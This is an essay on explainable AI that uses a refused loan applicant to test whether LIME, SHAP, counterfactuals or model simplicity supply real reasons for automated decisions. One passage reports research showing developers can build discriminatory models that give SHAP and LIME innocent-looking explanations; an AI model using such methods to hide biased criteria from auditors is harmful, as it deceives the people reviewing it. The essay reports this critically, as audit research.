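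The charge is strong against anyone who demands a complete causal account of an algorithm, since no loan officer could give one for a human decision. It is weaker against the demand for a rationale. If AI should meet the human standard, and that standard is to offer considerations that others can dispute, then an AI decision should come with such considerations too. A list of features is still not a rationale, despite the evidence that people confabulate, and Zerilli's test does not require one. A rule that the bank refuses everyone who uses more than 80% of their credit might predict its decisions perfectly and give Mara no reason to think them right.

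A double standard could also be ended by demanding more of people. Peters cites Maclure's reply that human decisions are made within institutions, where social checks and the norms of judging may make up for individuals' limitations. On this view, the bank's model should be compared with an officer whose files a manager can inspect and whose refusals an applicant can appeal, rather than with a shopper choosing stockings. The reply supports trust in human decisions only if the checks work. Where an official decides alone and nobody reviews the files, Zerilli and colleagues are right that having a human decide does not guarantee transparency.

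### When a false reason becomes a real one

Peters argues that the equal opacity argument leaves out what people do after giving a reason. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of relevant experience. This may not accurately describe the recruiter's thinking. But if the recruiter soon hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will object to the inconsistency. To avoid such criticism, people try to act in line with the reasons they have given. A reason that was inaccurate when first stated can then start to influence decisions, and so become a more accurate guide to them.

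Later choice-blindness experiments offer some support. When researchers showed people the same pairs of faces again, those whose chosen photograph had been swapped for the other tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had originally picked. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement, and some then received false feedback that they had supported the opposite view. Many accepted the feedback and gave reasons for that view. The change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

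According to Peters, a separate program that explains a black-box model has no comparable effect on the model. For example, a system might predict whether offenders will reoffend in a population where age and ethnicity are correlated. If the system relies on ethnicity but the explanation program reports that it relied on age, the explanation will stay false until a programmer notices the error, because the program has no influence over the system. A person making the decision who cited age would feel some pressure to use age from then on.

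The experiments show only that people stick to a choice or attitude they have defended, but Peters's argument requires them to apply the particular reason they gave. Peters also argues that stated reasons must be fairly reliable because people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, but inconsistency may go unnoticed. A recruiter could cite inexperience in every rejection while applying the standard more strictly to women, and no single applicant could tell. Peters acknowledges knowing of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

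Even successful self-regulation improves only future decisions. If the officer invented the policy after refusing Mara and has applied it faithfully ever since, later applicants can plan around it, but the policy did not cause the refusal. Consistency also does not make a reason good, since an officer might convince himself of a foolish rule and follow it for years.

The contrast with machines is also less sharp when people can change the model. A bank that tells applicants it does not count their postcode can remove postcodes from the model, test for features that act as substitutes and retrain it. Peters compares one human decider with one automated system and sets aside such combinations of people and algorithms, but a bank is usually a combination. For Mara, the important thing is whether somebody there is willing and able to change the model when it departs from the stated policy.

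A further argument from Peters concerns experts who cannot state their reasons. An experienced doctor may see at once what is wrong with a patient but have forgotten the principles that make the judgement sound. The intuition is opaque, but it may have developed through years of deliberate reasoning, corrected by teachers and colleagues. A model typically finds its correlations without this kind of education. This gives some reason to trust the doctor's unexplained judgement, provided the training was good. Peters concedes that people also absorb stereotypes and unjust practices during training, and that these can become just as automatic.

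### Whether the real motive matters

Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply differently to the equal opacity argument. They grant that nobody has adequate access to the biochemical processes behind a human decision, but consider those processes irrelevant. Administrative law, which governs decisions by public agencies, is concerned with motivating reasons, which are the factors that the decider actually considered and took to favour the decision. Such a reason can rest on a mistake, as in their example of a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. They argue that humans are not black boxes in this respect, because anyone can ask her why she refused, understand her answer and correct her mistake without knowing anything about her brain.

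This is a good answer to someone who compares a neural network with a network of neurons, but not to the psychologists, whose experiments had nothing to do with biochemistry. The participants who defended the wrong photograph were mistaken about their own choices, so when asked for their motivating reasons they gave confident, intelligible and false replies. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would need to show that officials do better, which they cannot do merely by pointing out that people commonly ask for reasons and accept the answers.

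They do identify a good reason for courts to care about what an official considered. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem. A rationale written afterwards by someone who never looked at the file could hide either fault.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reject the link between motivation and justification. They argue that an explanation in administrative law is meant to justify a decision, and that an official's private motives may have nothing to do with what justifies it legally. An official who has to explain a decision should give the institution's reasons, even if their own were different. The quality of these reasons matters, "and only that", so an AI system's lack of motives is no objection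 if it can produce legal reasons as good as a human's. Slosser and Olsen add that the human habit of inventing explanations is one of the main reasons the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewable.

Appeal courts seem to work as they describe. Babic and colleagues point out that a US appeal judge typically accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors in the decision. The appeal judge checks whether the stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge is, for example, a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police. Since several lines of legal argument can lead to the same result, a sound opinion can support a decision that the trial judge made for other reasons.

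Babic and colleagues accept that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant, however good the opinion was, but they regard this as an extreme exception. A corrupt judge could choose which witnesses to believe and then write a flawless opinion based on their testimony, and the appeal judge does not hear the witnesses again. Reviewing only the stated reasons is safe when the reviewer has grounds to believe that somebody established the facts honestly, and a bribe removes those grounds.

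An honest mistake can do the same damage. A reviewer who trusted the bank's file would see a borrower at 85% of her limit and a policy against lending to such borrowers, and would uphold the refusal. Bias could also escape this kind of review. A bank might apply respectable reasons for refusal strictly to one group and leniently to another. Every refusal letter would then contain a good reason, and someone would have to compare the refusals with the approvals to see the unfairness.

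So Slosser and Olsen are right about a decision whose rationale people can check completely. If Mara could verify every fact and accept every step of the reasoning, the refusal would be justified, however the officer or the 400 trees had reached it. She would also have little need to trust the bank. She needs trust for the parts she cannot check and for her next application, and in both cases it matters whether the bank really decides for the reasons it gives.

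## Why the features behind an output are not its reasons

Mara's loan officer stated a policy without showing that the bank's 400 trees follow it. To find out which features affect the trees' output, the bank could use LIME, the related method SHAP, or counterfactual explanations. Each gives facts about how the model produced her score of 0.30. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts can be the reasons for a decision, and the dispute is easier to judge once we know what the methods calculate.

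### A simple model around one case

LIME runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. In practice it uses a thousand copies or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic for Mara.

| Income | Credit use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (as recorded) | 85% (as recorded) | 0.30 |
| 30,000 | 65% | 0.52 |
| 38,000 | 85% | 0.51 |

Lowering credit use by 20 percentage points adds 0.22 to the score, or 0.011 per point. Raising income by 8,000 adds 0.21, or about 0.026 per thousand. A simple model that fits all three records is therefore

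score ≈ 0.30 + 0.011 × (85 − credit use in %) + 0.026 × (income in thousands − 30)

The explanation consists of the weights 0.011 and 0.026. These weights describe the simple model, and they describe the trees only as far as the two models agree near Mara's record. For an applicant with both improvements, the simple model predicts a score of about 0.73, but the trees might predict a quite different score.

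The weights also depend on which copies count as near Mara's record. A tree model's scores change in steps, so copies that differ from it by only a few pounds or a fraction of a percentage point might all score 0.30, and both weights would then be zero. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends methods like LIME but acknowledges that critics have focused on how to define the region an explanation covers.

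### Dividing a score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and they divide the gap between one applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. The share of feature j is

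φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out j

F is the set of all features and |F| is their number, while |S| is the number of features in S, which may be empty. v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the other features have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in the average score from adding j to S. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when all the features are put in a random order.

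The bank's model has two features, so S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half. The bank could use all its applicants as the reference group, or only those it approved.

| Values taken from Mara's record | Average score, all applicants | Average score, approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Credit use only | 0.65 | 0.70 |
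| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Measured against all applicants, the attributions are

income: ½ × (0.60 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.65) = −0.225

credit use: ½ × (0.65 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.175

Measured against approved applicants, they are

income: ½ × (0.80 − 0.90) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.70) = −0.25

credit use: ½ × (0.70 − 0.90) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.80) = −0.35

A bank that gives the feature with the largest number as its main reason would cite Mara's income in the first case and her credit use in the second, although neither Mara nor the model has changed.

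Both answers are calculated correctly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of reference data. Mara wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, so comparing her with approved applicants seems better. But the bank would still have to choose which ones. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tests two ways of choosing them and notes that neither follows from the Shapley rule. It also warns that when a lender groups related fields, the group's attribution does not show whether to tell the applicant about a high balance, a low limit or a high rate of use.

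The bank also has to choose whose credit use to fill in when only Mara's income is fixed. It could use applicants in general, or only those who earn about as much as she does. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls these the interventional and observational versions, and notes that TreeSHAP, the variant for tree models, offers both. With many features, software also has to estimate the averages from samples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists random sampling as another reason explanations of one decision can differ.

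Once the bank has fixed v, the Shapley rule, which SHAP uses, is the only one that meets four conditions. The attributions add up to the whole gap (−0.225 and −0.175 make −0.40, which is 0.30 minus 0.70). Features that contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. These are good conditions for dividing a number, but they do not test whether a feature should influence the decision, so the attributions for a model that marked people down for their star sign could still meet all four.

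Dividing the score among features can also hide that the decision depends on a combination of them. Compared with all applicants, Mara's income alone lowers the average score by 0.10 and her credit use alone lowers it by 0.05, but together they lower it by 0.40. The extra 0.25 comes from the combination, and SHAP splits it equally between the two features. The officer's policy excluded people with this combination, those with Mara's income who were close to their credit limits. Some versions of SHAP can report the joint effect separately, but a standard list of one number per feature cannot show the policy, even if the trees match it perfectly.

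### What would have had to change

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* gives the example of Tom, who would have got a loan if his salary had been at least £30,000. The table of altered records gives two such explanations for Mara. She would have scored above the threshold of 0.50 with credit use of 65% (0.52) or with an income of 38,000 (0.51).

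The bank can check each of these statements by running the model again, so it needs no reference group or simplified copy of the model. But someone must still choose which statements to send Mara, and that choice can affect what she does next. If she reads that credit use of 65% would have been enough, she may notice that hers is actually 60% and suspect a mistake in the record. If she reads only about income, she may start looking for a job that pays 8,000 more when she needs the record corrected. Both explanations are true of the model, but neither shows that the record is wrong.

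Attributions and counterfactuals also don't show whether credit use should count at all. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) distinguishes descriptive explanations of how an outcome came about from justifications, which connect the outcome to goals and principles that could make it right. Attributions and counterfactuals are descriptive. To get from "the model gives heavy credit use a negative weight" to "the bank should not lend to Mara", someone has to add that heavy users miss more payments, that the model's estimate of this effect is about right, and that the risk justifies refusing her. The officer's policy at least began to supply these steps.

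### Where the methods disagree and fail

Feature lists can be unreliable even as descriptions. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. Explanations can conflict even when both are correct. LIME measures how the score changes near Mara's record, while SHAP compares her with a reference group, so they could rank her two features differently. But a bank that reports either ranking as "the reasons" has to explain why that method measures the right thing.

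*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and developers can adjust how much the methods disagree. Practitioners then don't have to choose between conflicting lists of features, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested accuracy directly by generating artificial data from known formulas, so that each feature's contribution could be calculated. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method put the features in exactly the right order.

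| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, features with separate effects | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation, features that act in combination | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Share of attribution given to irrelevant features, combined effects | 63% | 50% |

Both methods did worse when features acted in combination, as Mara's do. The test may exaggerate their errors, because it took the correct answers from the formulas rather than from the trained network. The network had fitted its training data perfectly, including random noise, so it may have used some of the irrelevant features. Katakam also tested five methods on real data, including records of credit card default, and found little difference in how well they identified the features that mattered overall, which is a coarser question than why one person got a particular score.

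*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This includes inferring whether a feature is spurious and what a person could change to get a different result. The proof applies to fairly flexible models, including neural networks, and to methods whose attributions add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline output. The methods must also be linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions.

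A variation on Mara's case makes the result less surprising. Suppose nobody in the reference group uses between 70% and 84% of their credit. SHAP then never runs the model on anyone in that range, so the bank could change all the scores there without changing her attributions. Mara therefore cannot tell from the figure of −0.175 whether cutting her credit use to 80% would raise her score, lower it or leave it the same. The bank could find out by running the model once with her credit use set to 80%. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once people specify what they want to know, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method.

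A newer theorem concerns features that rise and fall together, such as credit use and card balances. If the bank added balances to its model, a version trained today might rely mostly on credit use, and an equally accurate version trained next month might rely mostly on balances. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. The bank could call the two features tied, which would be honest but give Mara no leading factor. The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for one fixed model, but it does mean that her main "reason" could change when the bank retrains, even if nothing about her or about lending has changed.

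*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) identifies conditions under which explanations are informative about a model. SHAP can be informative about shallow decision trees, and counterfactuals about functions whose output cannot change too quickly as the inputs change. Without such restrictions, common methods are uninformative. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is simple. If so, these methods cannot be useful in every case for the complex models that people use them to understand.

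Developers can also design discriminatory models so that SHAP and LIME return innocent-looking lists of features, as shown in work reviewed by Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They conclude that post hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same criteria to every group. A suspicious list may still justify an investigation, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but a clean list is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

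### A real pattern that is a bad reason

Even with better methods, the features behind an output would not be its reasons. Zerilli discusses a case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues on predicting pneumonia patients' risk of death. A system can learn from hospital records that patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The pattern is real, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients do better because doctors treat their pneumonia more aggressively.

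A perfectly faithful explanation might show that asthma lowered a patient's risk score. The score might be accurate for patients who get the usual aggressive treatment. But a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would withdraw the care that kept their risk low. The explanation would not reveal this danger, because it describes the model, not how hospitals treat patients.

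Doctors could recognise the problem because they know that asthma is a lung disease. Zerilli accepts that other patterns may be harder to judge. If a model finds a correlation that existing knowledge cannot account for, even a rich explanation may not enable a reviewer to assess the decision. Dismissing the finding just because it is surprising would also be rash.

A list of features that includes asthma can still alert doctors to a danger they would miss if they checked only the model's accuracy on past patients. But they have to judge for themselves whether asthma is a good reason for a low score.

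### Whether a model can have reasons

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that post hoc explanations often fail to identify the actual reasons for a decision because they are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact. Mara's two SHAP lists illustrate the lack of uniqueness. But Babic and Cohen seem to assume that the model has actual reasons, which is disputed.

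Zerilli makes the fullest argument that explainable AI can supply reasons good enough for assessing a decision. The argument builds on the demand that machines in human roles meet the same standard of explanation as people.

According to Zerilli, people usually meet that standard by citing beliefs and goals. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its aim, such as protecting the area's parks, not what was happening in the councillors' brains. Such an explanation is good enough if it is brief and lets others predict the decider's behaviour. Prediction matters because it tests whether the stated factors actually influenced the decision.

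But an explanation can predict a decision without identifying what someone could dispute about it. Zerilli imagines a model that uses prisoners' age and criminal history, both correlated with race, to predict whether they will reoffend. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but Zerilli thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It might alert a court to indirect discrimination. But a prisoner who wanted to challenge the score would need to know that it depended on criminal history, since the record of past offences might be wrong.

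Zerilli then treats the model as having beliefs and goals, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means interpreting something as a rational agent whenever this makes it easier to predict. The easiest way to predict a chess computer, for example, is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli takes the same approach to an image classifier. LIME had revealed that it told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow. In Zerilli's reading, the classifier concluded that the animal was a wolf because it saw snow and believed that snow indicates a wolf, which anyone can see is a bad reason.

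This shows that a feature can serve as a reason in an argument, but not that the explanation contains everything the argument needs. Zerilli concedes that such explanations only purport to justify a decision, and that assessing them requires prior knowledge of the field, such as the norms of prudent lending. Mara lacks that knowledge. So even if Zerilli is right, the list contains only a candidate reason, which someone else would have to defend.

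In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) expect more of an explanation. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager who thinks a candidate belongs in the top three, while a hiring system ranks her lower. Herbert cannot tell whether the system is biased or is accounting for something he missed, such as a tendency for people with her qualifications to leave quickly for better jobs. Without access to the system's reasons, his choice between its ranking and his own would be arbitrary, and Baum and colleagues argue that he could not then be fully responsible for it.

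To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on and what role each one played. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The bribe could count directly against her, or it could merely cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. The counterfactual that the system would have recommended her without the bribe does not show which role the bribe played. Similarly, in Mara's case, SHAP splits the joint effect of income and credit use equally between them, so its output does not show that each feature matters mainly in the presence of the other.

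Baum and colleagues therefore do not claim that current feature lists are reason explanations, and they say explicitly that LIME's are not, although developers could use them as a starting point. They propose building a simpler system that behaves like the original near the case in question and lets people read off its reasons and their roles. To apply the idea of reasons to machines, they treat a motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it.

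Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both positions. Graff divides theories of reason explanations into two families and argues that explainable AI fits neither. In the causal or dispositional family, a reason explanation cites states that move someone to act. Graff objects that a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, in which the decider takes something to count in favour of the action, and that it is unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to that.

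Baum and colleagues can reply that their functional definition does not require such an attitude. But if any information that helps determine an output is a reason, the definition no longer distinguishes acting for a reason from merely being influenced. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the visible position of the stockings helped determine which pair shoppers chose, but none of them thought that being on the right made a pair better. Under this definition, position was still their reason. Baum and colleagues might accept this for machines, since Herbert can check the information whatever people call it. But then calling the information a "reason" instead of a "cause" adds little except the suggestion that something weighed April's merits.

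On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a favourable light from the decider's point of view. Graff argues that whoever gives one must be able to answer accurately why the decider thought the consideration mattered, and that the decider must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. This is the more direct challenge to Zerilli. Zerilli can say that the bank's model has the goal of predicting repayment and has learned that heavy credit users repay less often, which does make the low score intelligible. But Zerilli admits that the goals of such systems are rather trivial, little more than doing what they do. It is the bank that has the concern that makes repayment matter. If Mara asks why her credit use should count, people at the bank can answer from their own concerns, but their answer is a reason for using the model's score, not the model's reason for giving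 it.

Graff concludes that these methods are better described as providing causal explanations, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on systems too much. The second point is a prediction about users and needs experimental support. The conceptual argument is persuasive about motivating reasons, but a feature can still point to a normative reason. Sneezing is a reason to suspect flu even if no model has ever taken it as one. This may be why Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, can argue that explainable AI may provide publicly assessable reasons for accepting the outputs of opaque systems in science, despite having argued elsewhere that its explanations do not regulate a model's later behaviour. Scientists can test whether a cited factor supports a conclusion without deciding whether the model had a motive.

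### Reasons for neurons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) look for reasons inside the network. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which produces a number (its activation) for every input. Hornischer and Leitgeb record a neuron's activation in a sample of situations and treat the list of numbers as a reason for some propositions and against others.

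To measure how strongly it speaks for a proposition A, they start with a probability for each situation, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The strength is

D = ½ × log( odds of A afterwards / odds of A before )

In a set of four equally likely pictures, two show the digit 3. If a neuron has an activation of 1 for those two and 0 for the others, the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e, about 2.72, and D is 0.5. A neuron equally active for all four would leave the odds unchanged and have a strength of 0.

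Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then stopped giving the correct answer in all the test cases. Making it identify a particular digit that was not there was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits. These interventions are better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible list, because they test how changes to the original network affect its output.

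The method therefore answers a common complaint about LIME, that it explains a substitute. It also identifies internal states that carry information about a proposition and affect the output, which makes the causal side of Graff's first family more definite. But it does not supply the normative attitude of taking one thing to favour another. Hornischer and Leitgeb's own example of a reason is black clouds, which are evidence of rain but have no such attitude. A neuron can likewise be evidence for "this is a 3" to an observer who knows how its activations line up with the labels. The researchers choose the situations and the propositions, and nothing in the calculation requires the network to regard the neuron as a reason.

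The method also does not answer the questions that Graff's second family requires. Hornischer and Leitgeb consider only epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, whereas a refusal is an action. Suppose the bank used a neural network and found a neuron that strongly supported the prediction "this applicant will miss payments". If the finding held up and the record were correct, the bank would have a reason to expect Mara to miss payments. Whether to refuse her would still depend on how much risk the bank ought to accept and how much a refusal would harm her, and examining the neuron would not settle either question.

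## Why the type of algorithm and the complexity of the model are not reasons

The bank could also answer Mara with "a gradient-boosted model with 400 trees". That answer gives the class of model (trees, rather than a regression or a neural network), the learning procedure (gradient boosting) and the size (400 trees). These facts are the same for every applicant, but they could still be evidence that the decisions are sound, just as a judge's legal training is some evidence that all of that judge's rulings are sound. Whether they are evidence depends on what they allow people to check.

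### Three ways to understand a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the learning procedure. People understand this procedure for linear models, which are weighted sums of features, because they can prove that training arrives at a single solution. They have no such proof for deep neural networks.

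The bank's model is clearer in some of these senses than in others. Suppose following each of the 400 trees means answering three questions. Someone calculating Mara's score by hand would have to answer 1,200 questions and add 400 numbers. They could do this in a day, but they still wouldn't understand the model as a whole. Yet each question is easy to understand, for example whether she uses more than 82% of her credit.

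A model's class alone does not show how transparent it is. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's readable parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, vaccination may have a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

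*No silver bullet* adds that explanations read off trees and rule lists can be correct but full of conditions that did not affect the decision. For example, a tree might first check whether Mara has held her job for two years, then reject anyone above 80% credit use either way. Her path through the tree includes the job check, even though it had no effect on the outcome. A program can find and remove such conditions quickly, but a person reading the tree may not notice them.

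### A simple rule and a large model

Imagine two other lenders. One follows a manager's one-line rule to refuse everyone from a particular postcode and approve everyone else. The other refuses applicants who would probably have less than 200 a month left for unexpected bills after repayments. It uses a neural network with millions of parameters to estimate that amount from bank transactions. Auditors have compared the estimates with what thousands of borrowers actually had left and found them accurate for every group they checked.

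| | Postcode rule | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person work through the whole model? | Yes | No |
| Do its parts have plain meanings? | Yes | Mostly not |
| Do people understand how it came about? | Yes, a manager wrote it | Only partly |
| Do its refusals have a good reason? | No | Yes |

Simplicity is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a decision. A refused applicant can fully understand the postcode rule, but living on a certain street is no reason to refuse someone a loan. The network fails Lipton's tests, yet its owner can tell an applicant, "We estimate that you would have 120 a month left," and defend the limit of 200. The applicant can dispute both numbers.

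A complex model is still harder to check. Everyone can see what the postcode rule does, but confidence in the network depends on the auditors' tests, which may have missed some kind of applicant. The example also assumes that the lender has a clear policy. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, from the US think tank Brookings, argues that public policies are often unclear because they are compromises between people with different goals. Its example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. Making a model more explainable will not resolve disagreement about what its decisions are meant to achieve.

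A nearest-neighbour model, which *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives as an example of a clear procedure, finds the past case most like the new one and copies its outcome. An explanation such as "We refused you because the borrower most like you missed payments" seems to give a reason based on precedent, but the strength of that reason depends on how the model measures similarity. If the bank compares people only by postcode, the same algorithm can reproduce the manager's rule.

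### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In the best-known argument for simple models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should build models people can read instead of explaining ones they cannot. An interpretable model is its own explanation. A post hoc explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person receiving it cannot tell whether their case is one of those. This argument favours simple models because people can read how they reach a decision, and does not treat simplicity itself as a reason for any decision.

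Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors, many of which staff enter by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three factors, the figure would be about 3%. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know it is missing. If they could read the model, they would know.

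The alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. A computer found the list by choosing, from all possible rule lists f, the one that minimises

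(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, which is one reason Rudin gives for why developers often prefer black boxes. Her other reason is commercial. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules they could apply themselves, and the company does not suffer when a typing error keeps someone in prison.

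Rudin therefore suggests a possible law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The proposal is strong because an organisation would give up only secrecy and some effort, and would gain a model whose mistakes people can find.

The formula favors short, accurate lists regardless of what their rules are, so choosing a list this way does not justify its rules. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that the list predicts his arrest because of his age and sex, and he can object that neither is a fair basis for detaining him, but the list contains no answer to that objection. Rudin also mentions the Burgess model of 1928, a much older scoring system whose points anyone could add up. It raised people's predicted risk of violating parole if they were a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

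### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become interpretable, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, though many researchers assume it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find faults in the data and then correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning.

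*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested two types of interpretable model and two types of black-box model on real data about house prices near Seattle and Portuguese students at risk of failing. They performed similarly on general measures of accuracy, as Rudin would expect, but the black boxes did better on a measure that covered only the quarter of cases a model ranked highest. That is often the measure that matters. For example, a school with money to tutor only a quarter of its students needs to know whether it has picked the right ones.

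Other evidence limits Rudin's claim. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complicated for intrinsically explainable models, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. In *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability*, Agarwal proves within a formal framework that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is fairer and more accurate. A simple rule has to treat different people alike, as the three-rule list does with all men aged 18 to 20. However, the improvement might be tiny, and a developer with limited data might never find the better classifier.

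Knowing which type of interpretable model a developer chose does not help much either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting quantities. But the methods had no stable ranking for sorting cases into two groups, as a lender does when it approves or refuses a loan, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably show which method would perform best. If Mara learned that her bank used a decision tree, she could not infer whether it predicted better or worse than a regression would have.

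### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin argues that accurate simple models exist because many models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

It is hard to defend a decision by citing the quality of the model, because equally good models can disagree about the same person. Suppose two models, both short enough to print on a card, each make the right decision for 90 of the same 100 loan applicants. If their ten mistakes are about different people, they disagree about 20 applicants. A bank that refused one of those 20 could say that its model was accurate and simple, but an equally accurate and simple model would have approved that person.

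Two careful loan officers may also disagree about a borderline case, but each can explain what decided it. Rudin acknowledges that models may disagree because of a small change in the data or the algorithm. Rudin sees this as an opportunity, since experts can choose from the set a model that makes sense to them. That would help if they could state their reasons for the choice, such as avoiding a feature that stands in for ethnicity. A bank could also have a person review the cases where good models disagree. Either way, the justification would come from the choice or the review, not from the type of model.

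### Interpretable language models

Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tables with meaningful columns. Language models work with text and have billions of parameters, so no person could simulate one. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs reported a language model, Steerling-8B, that people can at least partly decompose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has about 8 billion parameters and a special layer just before its output.

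The layer represents the text using concepts that people can understand. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 of these concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, some from known concepts and some from a remainder that the concepts do not capture. Users can therefore see which concepts raised a word's score and can suppress a concept to change the output without retraining the model. The model can also trace its outputs to parts of the input and to training data.

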